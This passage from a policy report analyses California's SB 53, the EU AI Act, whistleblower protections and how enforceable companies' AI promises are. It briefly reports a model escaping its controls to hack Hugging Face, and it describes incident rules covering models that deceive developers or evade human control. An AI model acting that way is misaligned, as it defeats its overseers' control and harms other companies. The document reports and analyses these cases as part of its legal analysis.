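SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, goes further than either kind of law on misleading statements by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

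A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including measuring dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and protecting model weights. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for most of these. One developer could promise outside tests before every release, while another could say that it considers them where appropriate, and both might satisfy the requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this regulatory approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

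The answers to the six questions are better than those for any voluntary principles:

| Question | Large developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The developer as a company |
| To do what? | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| By what measure? | Mostly the developer's own framework |
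| Who judges? | A court, if California's Attorney General sues |
| What follows a breach? | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| How can the text be changed? | The developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days |

The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Late amendments added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. Losing such a case would probably cost the company more through damage to its reputation.

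SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework. Anthropic, for example, could have dropped its duty to pause as long as it published the change and its reasons in time. Developers can also separate their legal duties from their wider promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy therefore doesn't automatically violate SB 53, but a false statement about keeping that promise could, because the ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

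### The first tests of SB 53

State officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A model can therefore escape its controls and break into another company without its developer having to report it.

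State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California made a mistake by not covering such incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill before signing SB 53.

Ambiguous wording in a framework can also make SB 53 hard to enforce. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as "High" for hacking ability. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and described its own wording as ambiguous. A court deciding the question would have to interpret a text that OpenAI wrote and could rewrite.

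Outsiders will not learn much about the incidents that developers do report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymous.

SB 53 also does not count the federal government's lawful activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required removing a safeguard the developer had promised in its framework, the contract would probably prevail.

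The federal government could weaken SB 53 further. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. Meanwhile, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*.

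### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
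|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus the revenue test | More than 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
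| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | European Commission |

A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would therefore face the EU's strictest duties and none of California's. The penalties differ even more. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, providers write a framework, follow it, and send the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk before releasing it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

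The EU arrangement has an advantage over California's because the Commission can decide that a provider has not adequately reduced a risk, even if the provider did everything its framework promised. However, the public may learn less than in California because the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary.

### What the safety laws leave out

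SB 53 covers three dangers: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and models that evade human control. These categories would not include a hiring model that wrongly rejected a million qualified people or a chatbot that revealed its users' private conversations.

The EU's Code requires signatories to examine similar dangers, plus harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the Code could cover discrimination that is widespread enough. Hiring tools come mainly under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which take effect later and include a duty to check data for bias.

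Most of the values that companies share therefore depend on other laws. Discrimination law applies to an unfair hiring tool, and data-protection law applies to careless use of personal data, whether or not the company has published a principle on the subject. These laws can be strong, but they don't make a company keep a promise that goes beyond them. If a company promises to explain every rejection and the law does not require explanations, a rejected applicant would have to rely on the rules against deception.

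Companies may respond by writing careful procedures for the risks these new laws cover and only listing fairness among their values. Meta has already done something similar, since it names who decides about catastrophic risks but not who decides about fairness.

### Reporting a breach

Before an engineer reports a problem, she needs to know whether the company has broken a law or only its own principles. California prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. An engineer who reports that the hiring tool "breaches our fairness principle" may therefore have no legal protection. She has a much better chance of protection if she reports the same problem by saying that group B's selection rate is only 53% of group A's and that she believes this is illegal discrimination.

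SB 53 adds stronger rules for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests a model's hacking abilities would probably qualify, while one who builds its hiring features would not. A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over her or the problem. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists.

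Suppose a covered employee tells the Attorney General that her company skipped a test its SB 53 framework required, and the company dismisses her a month later. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to employ her while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share reports with directors and officers each quarter.

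The main weakness of the whistleblower protections is that few people qualify for them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. One removed contractors, according to the California Assembly, so an outside specialist who tests a model for a few weeks has less protection than a staff member doing the same tests. Employees who aren't covered keep their rights under California's general law.

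The EU protects more people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. They can go straight to the authorities or, in some circumstances, to the press, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. But the report must still concern a breach of law, so an engineer in Paris who reveals that her company ignored its stated values would generally be no better protected than one in San Francisco.

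### Refusing work

Refusing work is riskier for employees than reporting concerns about it. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect disclosures but do not mention refusals. California's general law protects an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal, but not one who refuses lawful work because it conflicts with the company's principles. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that the law doesn't forbid.

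An engineer at Google in 2019 could therefore have quoted the weapons exclusion when she refused to work on missile guidance, but it would probably not have saved her job if her manager had insisted, because building missiles for an army is usually legal. American courts have sometimes treated definite promises in a staff handbook as part of the employment contract, but a public list of values is a much weaker basis for such a claim. The right to refuse that Google DeepMind's staff in Britain have asked for would fill this gap if Google put it in their contracts.

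### Five sentences, from most to least enforceable

1. **OpenAI says a central system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job.** This is a factual claim about controlling dangerous models, and the logs would show whether it is true. If OpenAI knew that the system usually took five minutes, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty for a false statement under SB 53. One slow response would probably not be enough.

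2. **IBM says its AI systems will notify users when they are interacting with AI.** Anyone who uses a system can see whether a notice appears, and the FTC or a state could treat a false claim as deceptive. The promise ranks lower because a regulator would first have to decide whether the "user" of a hiring tool is the recruiter or the applicant.

3. **Microsoft says it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.** Microsoft can enforce this rule against customers through its terms of service, as it did against the Israeli military unit. An outsider would find it much harder to enforce against Microsoft, because the company could say that it did not know what a customer had stored. The people whose calls the customer recorded have no contract with Microsoft.

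4. **Meta says its products should "work equally well for all people".** An engineer could test this if Meta chose a measure, but "should" makes it sound like an aspiration, and a court would probably treat it much as the Ninth Circuit treated HP's code. It could become risky for Meta if the company repeated it in an advertisement for a product that it knew worked badly for some groups.

5. **Google says it will develop and deploy AI where the benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".** Google makes this judgement itself, so someone suing over it would need evidence that Google did not believe its own assessment, such as an internal memo concluding that the risks were greater. An engineer who merely thinks Google weighed them badly has no legal claim.
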